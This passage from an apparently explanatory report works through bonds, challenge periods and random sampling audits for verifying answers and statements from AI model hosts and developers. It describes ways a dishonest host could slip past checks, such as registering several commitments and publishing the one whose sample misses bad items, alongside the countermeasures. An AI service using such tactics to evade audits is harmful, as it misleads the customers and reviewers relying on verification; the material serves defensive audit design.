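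An attacker could trigger the extension with baseless challenges, so the rules would need to limit its length. A challenger that still lacked the money when the longest allowed extension ended would have to let the remaining false claims through.

### Checking a random sample

The $1,667 batch bond assumes that a dishonest batch has a 5 percent chance of getting caught however many false answers it contains. Random sampling does better than that against widespread cheating. If an auditor selects each answer with probability *p*, the chance of selecting at least one of *k* false answers is

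1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a 10 percent sample has a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one bad item when there are fifty, but only a 10 percent chance when there is just one. The next table applies the same reasoning to one hourly batch, where each check costs $0.004.

| Answers checked per batch | Cost per day | Chance of catching 1 false answer | 42 false answers | 4,167 false answers |
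|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | $9.60 | 0.2% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 2,083 | $200 | 5% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Checking one random answer per batch can deter a host that cheats only to save on computing. If *k* of the 41,667 answers are false, the host saves $0.002*k* and is caught with probability *k*/41,667, so a bond a little above $83 makes cheating unprofitable for any *k*. All 24 bonds come to about $2,000 instead of $40,000, and the checks cost 10 cents a day. This works because the host loses the whole batch's bond if it is caught in a single false answer, and because somebody always makes the check.

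Spot-checking fails against a host for whom one false answer is valuable. If a false answer is worth $10,000 and the auditor checks only one answer per batch, the bond would have to exceed $400 million. Checking 5 percent of the answers would reduce that to $200,000. A customer about to rely on an important answer should therefore check it directly.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers checks on proprietary models, suggests that clients can concentrate their samples on the parts of a computation that matter most to them. The host must not know these priorities before it commits to its results, or it can cheat on the parts the client is less likely to check.

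The draw also has to be unpredictable. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the data holder first registers its commitment with several independent servers. A public network that emits a random number every three seconds then determines the sample. A holder might still register several versions of the same data and publish only one whose sample misses the bad items. With ten bad items out of 1,000 and a 10 percent sample, five secret attempts raise the holder's chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. The protocol therefore allows only one commitment under each agreed name, such as "answers from 3 to 4 p.m.", and treats a refusal to reveal a selected item as a failed audit.

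An auditor can also check part of each selected answer. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, has the party running the model commit to every layer's outputs and prove only a random selection of them. In its example, 10 out of 100 answers are false, and the auditor samples 25 answers and six of the ten layers in each. If each false answer has one false layer, the auditor has about an 81 percent chance of catching at least one false answer, with 15 percent of the work of checking everything.

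Lin and Zhang use sampling to remove most of the host's up-front bond. Their system holds back a worker's pay for, say, seven days and takes all of it if an audit finds cheating. A worker with more jobs has more unpaid earnings to lose, so the system can audit a smaller share of its jobs. They calculate that about 0.32 reruns per worker per day are enough, whether the worker handles 200 jobs a day or 20,000. That figure assumes that an audit detects 90 percent of cheats, and it includes a safety factor of two.

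At half a cent per answer, the invented host would have $35,000 in unpaid earnings after a week. It wouldn't need to raise that money as a bond, but it would have to pay for electricity and hardware while it waited for its earnings. The calculation assumes that cheating on an answer never gains the worker more than the price of that answer, so it doesn't apply to the $10,000 lie.

False alarms limit this method more than volume does. Lin and Zhang find that if honest workers will accept losing 1 percent of their income to mistaken penalties, the audit can wrongly flag at most 0.9 percent of honest jobs. Above that limit, no audit rate works, however large the network. TAO may meet this standard, but the tests of agents' promises would not, because at their measured error rates the same formula implies that an honest provider would lose about 9 percent of its income.

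The penalty-free audits that Alves and colleagues propose could also help challengers avoid risking bonds needlessly. A watcher could request an audit first and post a bond only if the result looked wrong.

### A few statements a year

Suppose a developer makes four major statements a year and backs each with a bond. Each statement is open to challenge for 30 days, a dispute lasts another 60, and each side posts $1 million per statement. Even if the developer publishes all four statements on the same day, only four claims are live, so a cap of four live claims would never delay it. A challenger who contested all four would need $4 million.

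An attacker who tried to block all four statements by challenging them without good reason would lose $4 million and delay their final acceptance by up to two months. The developer could keep selling its products in the meantime, unless a law or contract required the statements to be final first.

An honest challenger would find it hard to raise $1 million for even one dispute. Pools and loans are more practical here than for chat answers because supporters have a month to raise the money and need to study only one statement. Locking up $1 million for 90 days costs about $12,300 at 5 percent interest, which a foundation or an industry group could afford. But lenders and contributors would want to see the evidence, and much of it might be confidential.

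Sampling the statements makes little sense, because checking one out of four leaves three unexamined, but sampling can help with the evidence behind a statement. Karamuk and colleagues designed their protocol partly for private AI tests, whose owners keep the questions secret to keep them out of training data. If a developer's score rests on 1,000 secret questions, the developer could commit to all of them and reveal a random 100. Reviewers would very probably notice if 50 of the 1,000 questions were flawed, and the other 900 would stay secret for future tests.
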